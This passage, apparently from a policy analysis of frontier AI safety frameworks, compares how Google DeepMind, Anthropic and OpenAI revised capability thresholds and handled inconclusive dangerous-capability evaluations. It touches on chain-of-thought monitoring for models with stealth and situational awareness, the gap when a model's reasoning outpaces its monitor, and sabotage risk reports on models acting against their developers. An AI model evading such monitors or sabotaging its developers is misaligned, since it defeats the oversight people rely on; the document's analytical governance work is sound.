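The main addition is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a threshold below the CCLs for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. Unlike an alert threshold, which is only a warning sign, a TCL is a level of dangerous capability with its own requirements. Google defined two TCLs. The TCL for CBRN weapons covers the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the CCL, where the attacks could cause significant harm. The TCL for stealth and situational awareness repeats the first instrumental reasoning level almost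 word for word.

For weapons, the requirements depend on what the assessment finds:

| Finding | Before external release | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| below both levels | nothing further | nothing further |
| TCL reached | Google must judge the risk that remains after safeguards acceptable | a level that Google judges adequate |
| CCL reached | the same, supported by a safety case | Security Level 2+, or another level that Google judges adequate |
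| inconclusive | no rule | no rule |

The weapons TCL partly fills the gap that version 3.0 left, and it is the most useful tightening of the weapons rules in any version. Suppose the TCL is 20% success and the CCL is 50%. The invented model, with an interval of 22% to 61%, would be above the TCL, but it would be uncertain whether it had reached the CCL. Google would at least have to assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before releasing the model. Under version 3.0, the same evidence would have led to a response plan with no stated condition on release.

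The effect of the TCL depends on where the line between it and the critical level falls. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, pointed out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain the difference in practice. There is no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation, so an uncertain result in those areas still has no lower threshold to fall back on. If staff cannot tell whether a model has reached the TCL, they face the original problem again at the lower level.

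The stealth and situational awareness TCL handles doubt differently. Google kept "cannot rule out" in the definition, which in effect makes it a mild rule-out trigger. Once a model has reached the level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can also accept the risk by judging that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous, which again puts the burden of proof on Google.

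This is considerably tighter than the illustrative section of version 3.0. It is harder to judge whether it is also tighter than version 2.0. Google has now committed to a process, but monitoring follows only if the assessment shows a need for it, and no clause covers a model whose reasoning has become too advanced for the monitor. The framework also does not identify the tests that would decide whether Google can rule out the danger.

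Among its smaller changes, Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for misuse CCLs from Level 2 to a new Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google also removed "for example" from its acceptance criteria, so the listed conditions now read as requirements. Both changes tighten the rules that apply once a model reaches a CCL, although Google may still judge that lower security is adequate.

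The rule on when to retest a model became looser. Under version 3.0, meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement were enough to require a new assessment. Google must now also believe that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. If staff see a large improvement but have no particular reason to think it matters for safety, they may run lighter tests to check but need not run the full assessment, so whoever wants more testing has to justify it.

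Google assumes that a model has reached a TCL or CCL only when it skips the assessment for a low-risk external release. It may skip the assessment only if the responsible company body finds that the risk would be acceptable "even if the model has reached" that level. If the assumed level is a CCL, the body also needs a safety case.

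## The reasons the developers gave

Developers explain their revisions in changelogs, announcements and sometimes posts by staff. Many of the explanations are sensible, but they often support changing a rule without supporting the direction the developer chose. Anthropic, for example, cited the weakness of its tests both when it adopted a rule-out default in October 2024 and when it dropped that default in February 2026. Some reasons would justify a stricter default as easily as a looser one, and several justify only more discretion for the company.

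### Fixed tests go out of date

In its October 2024 changelog, Anthropic gave two main reasons for replacing preset tests with an affirmative case. Preset tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

The worry about missed risks supports a stricter default, because a dangerous model will have weak safeguards if the tests miss a new danger, while the worry about excessive caution supports a looser one. An affirmative case addresses both worries, since staff can look beyond the listed tasks and also argue that a high score on them means little. The slowness of board approval is a reason only to give staff more discretion. Board approval also gave people outside the testing team a say, which Anthropic could have preserved by asking the board to approve a standard of evidence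 instead of each test.

None of these reasons explains the clause that made the policy strict, which attached a consequence to failing to make an affirmative case. Anthropic could have required the case without that consequence. In the changelog it said only that safety cases had inspired its new processes. It hardly argued in public that doubt should count against the developer, so it had little reasoning of its own to rebut when it later changed its position.

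### The science is immature

Anthropic dropped its 6x buffer because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the precise buffer needed. It now strengthened safeguards when it was unsure whether a model could help with weapons. But it set no threshold for cyberattacks, partly because it might later find stronger safeguards unnecessary, for example if defenders could use the same abilities.

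OpenAI made a similar choice in general terms in April 2025, when it set five criteria for giving a capability its own thresholds. The capability must be measurable, and the harm must be plausible, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of the first criterion, a danger that nobody can measure well has no trigger. OpenAI dropped its nuclear threshold partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also pointed out that anyone trying to build a bomb faces large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, which is a better reason to worry less.

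The immaturity of the science therefore doesn't settle which way a default should go. If nobody can say how far a test score is from a dangerous capability, it is unclear how anyone could show that a model is "sufficiently far" from one, as Anthropic's 2024 policy required. The affirmative case also required forecasts of how much a model would improve. Anthropic hoped to refine these until they "can be relied upon for risk judgments", which suggests that they were not yet reliable enough.

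A defender could reply that an affirmative case needs only a lower limit on how far the model is from being dangerous. Suppose staff believe that a model would need between 10 and 1,000 times its present effective compute to become dangerous. They cannot design a test that triggers at exactly one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, because they do not know what that level is. But on the rough estimate for the six-month rule, a model can gain only about 7x before its next full assessment, which is less than even the low end of the range. Now suppose the next model has four times the effective compute. The range becomes 2.5x to 250x, and the case fails because the low end is below 7x, although the middle of the range, about 25x on a multiplicative scale, is still well above it.

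On balance, immature science seems a good argument for a rule-out trigger, because a buffer of the wrong size leaves the old safeguards in place. The argument holds only if the people judging the case admit their uncertainty. The drawbacks of restricting harmless models also grow as the required safeguards become more demanding.

### Testing takes time

Anthropic found that a three-month cycle pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of more comprehensive ones, so it decided to test less often. OpenAI had the same difficulty but chose frequent testing, arguing that tests had to keep up because it was releasing models more often. It therefore relied on automated tests and used deep dives partly to check them.

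Anthropic's reason supports a looser schedule in exchange for better evidence, which should leave fewer results in doubt. OpenAI's reason supports more frequent but rougher tests, which should produce more doubtful results. That is an argument for deciding in advance how to handle such results, which OpenAI did not do. OpenAI also took the pace of releases as given, although a company under the same pressure could release models more slowly.

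### Anthropic's admitted lapses

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it listed four instances in which it had not met the literal requirements of version 1.0. The list helps test the reasons Anthropic gave, because each lapse involved a rule that it then changed or clarified.

| What Anthropic admitted | What it changed in version 2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | doubled the interval to six months | looser |
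| It replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy, possibly without a policy update that the old wording required | dropped preset tests | more discretion |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N or prompting a model to reason step by step | required staff to match the resources of a realistic attacker | stricter |
| It did not design its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer | dropped the buffer | more discretion |

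Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six after overrunning it by three days, or about 3%. It said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation. That is some evidence for a longer interval, but a short grace period would have solved the problem Anthropic described.

The missing elicitation techniques matter most for the default. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. If testers allow 20 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, it succeeds about 64% of the time. A team that allows only one attempt can honestly report a low score for a model that is over a 50% threshold, so the lapse is a strong argument for requiring staff to justify low scores, as version 2.0 did.

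Anthropic said it was not worried about the missing buffer, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. This is reasonable, but a buffer is also easiest to set when progress is smooth. If progress came in sudden jumps, both the buffer and the informal forecasts that replaced it would fail.

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. Most of the changes in the table are consistent with the need for more flexibility.

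### Thresholds proved ambiguous

In the February 2026 post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time the studies finish.

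Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, expects a company to remain for a long time in a "grey zone" where it can neither make a good case that risks are low nor convince others that they are high. He was giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to drop a rule-out default, which is meant for ambiguous cases. Anthropic reported that it had taken a precautionary approach in such cases and had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. But its hope of persuading governments and rivals to act failed, because its own uncertainty weakened the evidence it had expected to gain from crossing a threshold.

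The case for loosening therefore depends on two further reasons Anthropic gave: that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to meet. For the second, it cited RAND, which describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

These reasons apply to the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It did not discuss keeping the rule-out clause only where it knew it could meet the safeguards. For example, the lower AI research threshold in version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment, both of which were within reach. A narrower revision could have kept the rule-out clause for that threshold.

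### Pressure on the people who assess the model

Karnofsky also gave a reason that Anthropic left out of its announcement. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown. He thought this would have been very damaging to Anthropic and of little benefit to the public, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

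This is unusually frank, and it is a serious problem for any framework in which a company judges itself. But it is mainly an argument against severe penalties. Staff working under a rule-in trigger have the same incentive to conclude that a model is below the threshold, and they can do so without writing an affirmative case that others might check. Independent review would be another remedy. Karnofsky favours it but calls it high-stakes and experimental, because a reviewer would see very sensitive information and Anthropic has almost no experience of the process.

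He expected that staff would find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports once the conclusions no longer carried such consequences. A later decision gives some support to that prediction. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A company under the old pressure might well have relied on its judgement of the released model and not disclosed that it had met the threshold. But this is a single case, and nobody can know what Anthropic would have declared under version 2.2.

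### Rivals will not wait

All three developers' frameworks take rivals' conduct into account, mostly to justify weaker requirements. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund treat the collective action problem as the company's main justification in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their commentary on the new policy.

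The argument is about pauses, but a rule-out trigger often requires something much less demanding. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards alone and stayed competitive. The argument also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Any developer can make that claim about itself, and if they all do, none of them slows down.

Karnofsky objects to one company binding itself to a burden of proof while others do not, but not to placing that burden on developers in general. If governments asked him how to keep risks low, he would suggest something like drug regulation, in which developers must make the case that their systems are safe. He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its footnote about competitors, but decided against it because other companies might learn that they could scrap such commitments whenever they became inconvenient.

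Karnofsky also argued that a unilateral pause in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, though he allowed that a pause could be right in other circumstances. Nine months later, as Eadicicco reported, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is consistent with his view, since he wanted the company to be free to pause without having promised to, but it weakens any general claim that holding back alone does a company too much harm.

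OpenAI reasoned in April 2025 that a rival's release of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards could raise the baseline risk and limit what its own safeguards achieve. This is plausible, because if anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, refusing the same request in ChatGPT prevents less harm. But each developer that relaxes its safeguards raises the baseline risk for the next one. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival.

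Google has explained less. In September 2025 it allowed its safety cases to take account of other companies' weaker safeguards, but Flynn and colleagues did not mention this when they announced the new version of the framework.

### Reserving the strictest rules for the worst risks

Anthropic and Google both argued that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to focus its most stringent safeguards on the riskiest models and leave more flexibility for the rest. Flynn and colleagues gave a similar reason for the sharper thresholds in the third version of Google's framework. This argument doesn't help when a model's risk is unknown, and a company that raises its thresholds for this reason will have to examine fewer models closely.

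Flynn and colleagues added that Google continues to apply safety and security measures before a model reaches a CCL. If so, raising the thresholds reduces protection less than the text suggests. In April 2026, seven months after narrowing its CCLs to the most severe threats, Google added the tracked levels below some of them to spot "less extreme risks sooner". That reason supports a stricter default.

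In its 2025 explanation, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. A rule-out trigger requires the developer to make this kind of argument. OpenAI now expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it would not be able to make the argument for much longer. It concluded only that it needed better safeguards and more planning, and left its trigger unchanged, though the same expectation could have led it to require strong safeguards unless it could still show that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

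The same history explains why OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had no operational role. If every model was weak enough to pass, the old medium ceiling never stopped a release. But a limit can be useful before any model reaches it, and OpenAI removed this one just as it expected more dangerous models.

### How far to trust the explanations

A company's published reasons are good evidence of what it is willing to defend, and outsiders can check them against the changes they are supposed to justify. They are much weaker evidence of why the company acted, since staff may disagree about the reasons. Karnofsky remarked that people at Anthropic had different accounts of what had changed. Anthropic's announcement emphasized slow government action, but he thought that was nothing new and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

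In the changelog for its May 2025 revision, Anthropic explained that it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard because the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. Karnofsky later wrote that some staff had thought the standard covered even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. He did not link this to the revision, and a safeguard can be both unnecessary and unachievable, but the changelog did not mention feasibility.

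Karnofsky began pushing for the move to version 3.0 in February 2025. A month later, Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold, with the ASL-4 safeguards that he came to regard as out of reach. For about a year, the public policy contained commitments that Karnofsky, who was leading its replacement, wanted to change. Most of the biological evidence that Anthropic cited in 2026 appeared after he began pushing for the new version, so it may have strengthened his case but cannot have been the original reason for it.

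Commercial motives are the obvious reasons a company might leave unstated, but Karnofsky discusses them openly. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits will produce a backlash against safety work. Of the three companies, OpenAI came closest to stating a commercial reason when it cited more frequent releases. The companies may have had commercial reasons for other changes too, but their silence is not evidence either way.

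The developers published no reason for some changes. Flynn and colleagues described Google's earlier approach to misalignment as exploratory, but did not mention that the new version dropped both the option of a hold and the only explicit rule-out clause.

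## What the developers did when tests were inconclusive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI made the same kind of decision twice that summer, although its framework did not require it. By February 2026 Anthropic's newest model had roughly reached the scores below which the company could rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed it mainly by consulting its staff.

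| Model | Threshold in doubt | The developer's words | Did the framework require stronger safeguards? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | ASL-3 | results "do not comprehensively rule out risk" | no | kept ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | "unable to rule out ASL-3" | yes | applied ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | High, biological and chemical | no "definitive evidence" | no | treated both as High |
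| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | ruling out "becoming increasingly difficult" | no, once executives were satisfied | found no crossing, but wrote a sabotage risk report |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | no | tightened security and paused some work |

### Claude 3 Opus: low scores that staff did not fully trust

Claude 3 Opus was the first model to go through a full round of tests under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) gives the threshold and result for each area.

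| Area | Anthropic's bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | passes at least half of five tasks, where one success in ten tries is a pass | failed at least three |
| Biology, trial with people | people below expert level gain more than 25% in accuracy over using Google alone | minor gain |
| Biology, question sets | a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets | below the bar |
| Cyberattack | one success in five tries in at least two of six classes of expert task, and experts find the transcripts worrying | 30% on one task, with substantial hints; experts not worried |

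The model met none of the bars, so Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. Version 1.0 required nothing more, because the burden of proof moved to the company only after a model met the trigger. But Anthropic did not regard the low scores as conclusive. The model did worse than Claude 2.1 on some tests of biological design, which suggested that staff had not drawn out everything it could do. Better prompting or fine-tuning might also have fixed some of its failures in cybersecurity. Anthropic relied on the margin in its bars to allow for these possibilities.

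Staff sometimes gave the model an easier version of a replication task, reasoning soundly that a model that fails the easy version would also fail the full one. They also sometimes stopped before ten tries if the model kept failing without making progress. This is more questionable, because for a model with a 10% chance of passing on each try, stopping after five cuts the chance of at least one pass from about 65% to about 41%.

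Version 2.0, seven months later, would have made these doubts harder to set aside, because it required staff to demonstrate that their elicitation was good enough. Anthropic might still have met that requirement. An employee on the team that stress-tests its evaluations later said that under-elicitation had been significant in the tests Anthropic reviewed in 2024, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for the risk of crossing one to be low.

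### The yellow line

In a later report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called the bar of half the replication tasks a "yellow line". The same employee explained that a red line is the dangerous capability itself, while a yellow line is the test score past which staff can no longer rule out that the model has that capability, so the yellow line should be lower than the red one.

A critic objected that Anthropic had quietly changed its policy. Version 1.0 had defined an ASL-3 model partly by a "50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix. The critic took this to mean that a model that passed half the tasks was an ASL-3 model, and argued that by calling the same score a warning, Anthropic had raised the threshold without amending the policy. The employee replied that they disagreed only about terminology.

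Another reader pointed out that the appendix described the five tasks as examples and placeholders for a wider class of simpler precursors to real self-replication that take an expert two to eight hours. If the threshold was half of that wider class, the five tasks were only a sample, and Anthropic had not clearly changed anything. The critic accepted this and withdrew the accusation.

This reading creates a different problem, because a sample with the same pass mark as the threshold gives no early warning. A model that can pass 60% of all such tasks is over the threshold, but it has about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of five tasks drawn at random. For a model exactly at 50%, the chance is 50%. The bar could still be cautious if one success in ten tries is a much more lenient standard than the threshold's, but version 1.0 did not set a separate standard for the threshold.

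Anthropic soon described its approach in rule-out terms. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (20 May 2024), it committed to demonstrating that red line capabilities are absent or, if it could not, to "taking action as if they are" present. Its formal policy did not include such a rule until five months later. Anthropic also explained why a company might never finish ruling out a capability. It could not guarantee that it was eliciting everything, and it saw no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

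### Claude Opus 4: a score under the bar that still left doubt

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to release under ASL-2, but saw some improvement on biological tests. Before testing its next, most advanced model, the company decided to give it stronger safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became mandatory and to start learning how to improve them.

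The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which Anthropic uses to establish that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which it uses to establish that a model has crossed one. These are types of test, whereas a rule-out trigger is a rule about safeguards. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they typically need trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations, on which a high score could raise doubt but could not prove that the model had crossed the threshold. A developer with this set of tests would hardly ever have to act under a rule-in trigger.

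The most informative test was a controlled trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write the kind of detailed plan an attacker would need. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
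|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70x |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53x |

Anthropic's analysis suggested that uplift of 2.8x or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5x or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53x, which on a literal reading passed the rule-out test. Anthropic nonetheless decided that this was "sufficiently close" to leave it unclear whether ASL-3 applied.

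The trial's small size supports that decision. Anthropic did not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations among about nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift from Claude Opus 4 runs from about 1.8x to 3.6x, which includes the bar of 2.8x. If they are standard errors or confidence limits, the interval is wider. If they are standard deviations, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2x to 2.5x, below the bar, which fits Anthropic's decision to clear that model.

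Staff could use the trial to clear a model or leave it in doubt, but they could hardly have used it to show that a model was over the upper bar. With the control group at 25%, even an average score of 100% would be an uplift of only 4x. Anthropic offered an alternative bar of 0.8 in "raw uplift", but if that means the difference between the two groups' average scores, no model could have scored above 0.75.

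Other tests gave mixed results. Two long virology tasks required an agent to complete a process of several steps. Anthropic had decided that a score under 50% would rule out a threshold crossing, a score over 80% would count towards ruling one in, and any score in between would require more evaluation.

| Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
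| Long virology task 2 | the same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology multiple choice | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| Biological weapons knowledge | beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory biology question sets | human level on all four | three of four | none clearly reported at human level on all four |

The virology multiple choice test was no longer informative, because the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts. Anthropic also thought the grading of the knowledge questions was unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. But both models made critical errors, and every participant in the uplift trial had a critical failure. A committee that required proof that a model had crossed the threshold could reasonably have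 found this evidence insufficient.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored between the two bars on both long virology tasks, so by Anthropic's own scheme those results did not rule out a crossing. Anthropic had also run its uplift trial on an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model. It planned further testing but did not expect this to change its determination, and it released the model under ASL-2. The weight of evidence probably favoured that decision, since the specialists found the model similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the rule-out trigger left much to judgement, as Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 with two scores over the lower bar but treated another model as doubtful even though its uplift was under the bar.

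### Whether the policy required ASL-3

Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the safeguards as a choice, saying the company's policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by giving a model more protection than Anthropic is sure it needs. The same page states that Anthropic must raise its safeguards if it has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, and that it had not determined this for Claude Opus 4.

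Under that wording, the outcome was required. Version 2.2 of the policy, which had taken effect earlier that month, allowed Anthropic to release the model under ASL-2 only if it completed the showing, and it had not. Anthropic could have delayed the release while it continued testing, but it said that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds, so the delay might have been long. In this case, the rule-out trigger probably let the company release the model sooner than a requirement for certainty would have.

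The "act as though" clause was therefore binding, but it may not have caused the decision. Anthropic had already planned the upgrade, and readiness was one of its reasons. The clause may have influenced the plan, since the company knew it would soon be unable to make the showing. But OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests that a company without such a clause could also have prepared early.

Anthropic's safeguards were fairly narrow. It added classifiers, which are separate models that monitor requests and answers and block harmful ones. At first these covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safety measures. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems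 that hold the model's weights. It expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs, which made this precaution easier to choose than one that required halting a product.

Anthropic also had to rule out the next threshold, CBRN-4, and the evidence for this was less direct. One test of creative biology had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic treated a score similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as weak evidence that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic did not rely heavily on this result, because models can cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.81 when testers kept the best of 30 answers to each question, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right.

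Claude Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out thresholds on four of six computational biology tests. An outside expert who questioned the model over two days thought it was unlikely to help other experts to a seriously concerning degree. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from CBRN-4, and kept open the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below CBRN-3. By February 2026 Anthropic still found the biological evidence ambiguous, and the ASL-3 protections remained in place.

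### OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical weapons. It did the same in August with the reasoning version of GPT-5. In both cases it acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its decision as precautionary.

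The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to choose the High classification, since it has no clause for cases where the Safety Advisory Group remains unsure. The choice committed OpenAI to all the duties that come with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached similar outcomes within about three months, although only Anthropic had a rule-out trigger. A developer can evidently act on doubt without one. But the comparison is a poor test of whether the trigger matters, because both companies had been preparing safeguards for this danger, and OpenAI decided after its closest rival had accepted the same burden. Neither decision shows what OpenAI would do if it were unprepared, or if a rival had just released a similar model without safeguards.

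The public record probably also overstates how often companies choose caution. A company that applies stronger safeguards because of doubt has good reason to announce it. If a committee without a rule-out duty has doubts but decides against stronger safeguards, it can report that the model did not reach the threshold, and outsiders may never learn how close the decision was.

Google's cases are harder to compare because an alert threshold is only a warning. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the weapons threshold. Google released both models. Version 2.0 of its framework, then in force, required only an assessment and a response plan, so it allowed a release even if the assessment was inconclusive.

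### Claude Opus 4.6: ruling out by survey

Anthropic's tests for AI research began to lose their value while the rule-out clause was still in force. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (about 33%) at a data-cleaning task. Anthropic had set 20% as the limit for ruling out the ability to do software tasks of two to eight hours, and it declared the test "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". The model was still below the limit on a second test, solving an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems, and well below most of the limits for the higher AI R&D-4 threshold. All the researchers Anthropic surveyed agreed that the model could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

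A developer can reasonably drop a test that a model has passed, since the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. But the pass is still evidence against ruling out a dangerous capability. If a developer drops each test as its models pass it and does not replace it with a harder one, the remaining evidence comes from tests that the models still fail or from opinion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in February 2026 that the model had "roughly reached" the benchmark scores Anthropic had set for a straightforward rule-out of AI R&D-4. The company therefore based its decision mainly on employees' impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job at Anthropic, even with better tools in the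 near future.

If the 16 people surveyed were a random sample of staff, a 95% interval for the share who believed the model could do the job would run from 0% to about 19%. A more serious problem is that a larger survey would still measure only the beliefs of people who work for the company and use the model in similar ways. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also found that the conclusion rested mainly on the survey, because the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests. METR noted that one respondent never directly answered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing a junior employee within three months.

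The survey is still evidence, because researchers who use a model daily are well placed to notice that it loses track of a long project, and Anthropic's threshold covers a whole job. But in 2025 the model had failed most of the tests, so the survey agreed with them. In 2026 the model passed most of the tests, and the survey had to outweigh them.

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" either AI R&D-4 or CBRN-4, but warned that both thresholds were becoming harder to rule out. Version 2.2 of the policy required a stronger claim, that the model was also unlikely to reach a threshold in the following months. Because the executives were satisfied, the policy did not require Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed a threshold, though a strict reader could have concluded that it did.

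### Sabotage risk reports

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Sabotage risk is the chance that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The reports exclude cases in which people deliberately use a model to do harm.

Anthropic had already tried the method on Claude Opus 4. It finalised a pilot report in October 2025 and published it with reviews from its own stress-testing team and from METR (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the report was "not currently load-bearing" (the company's compliance did not depend on it).

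Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026, was closer to a substitute for ruling out the threshold. Anthropic said it did not want to rely solely on assessments it considered too subjective, and argued in the report that the overall risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

Version 2.2 attached two safeguards to AI R&D-4, the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case about misalignment. The ASL-3 Security Standard already applied to Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic intended its sabotage reports to serve as the written case. In practice, Anthropic did most of what a precautionary classification would have required, without classifying the model. A formal classification would also have required it to show that the model did not need still stronger safeguards.

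The commitment's trigger was also easier to apply than AI R&D-4. Anthropic had to decide whether a new model was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which it could test directly, rather than whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Any clear improvement would lead to a report. This was a stricter default for models beyond Opus 4.5 than the policy's, which required a report only if executives could not rule out the threshold.

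Anthropic announced no comparable step for CBRN-4, although its warning covered both thresholds. The obvious difference is the work involved. The company could write a report about misalignment within weeks, whereas it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards that it had not finished defining. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find models below the higher thresholds is consistent with this explanation. However, the evidence on biology may also have been stronger, so the work involved was not necessarily the reason.

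Two weeks after the report, version 3.0 replaced the clause. Later system cards for new models have a different purpose. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic discussed how the new results affected the analysis in its latest Risk Report.

### Cyber capability in 2026

In Astra's case, OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal work 25 days before it designated the model as Critical. If it had waited for that finding, some of the work would have continued under weaker protection on a model that turned out to be over the threshold. OpenAI deserves credit for acting early, but its framework does not guarantee that it will do so again.

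Further evidence resolved the doubt about Astra within a month, while the doubt about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons lasted at least nine months. A default matters more when doubt persists, because the safeguards it requires may stay in place for most of a model's commercial life.

Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since October 2024, so none of its cyber decisions since then can be a response to a trigger in its policy. It has still restricted what its strongest models will do. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic gave the model the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5 but relaxed one of them. Customers at every access level may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is useful for defence. The safeguards still block searches in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible,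 but its policy did not require it to show that the change was safe.

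## How outside reviewers judged the revisions

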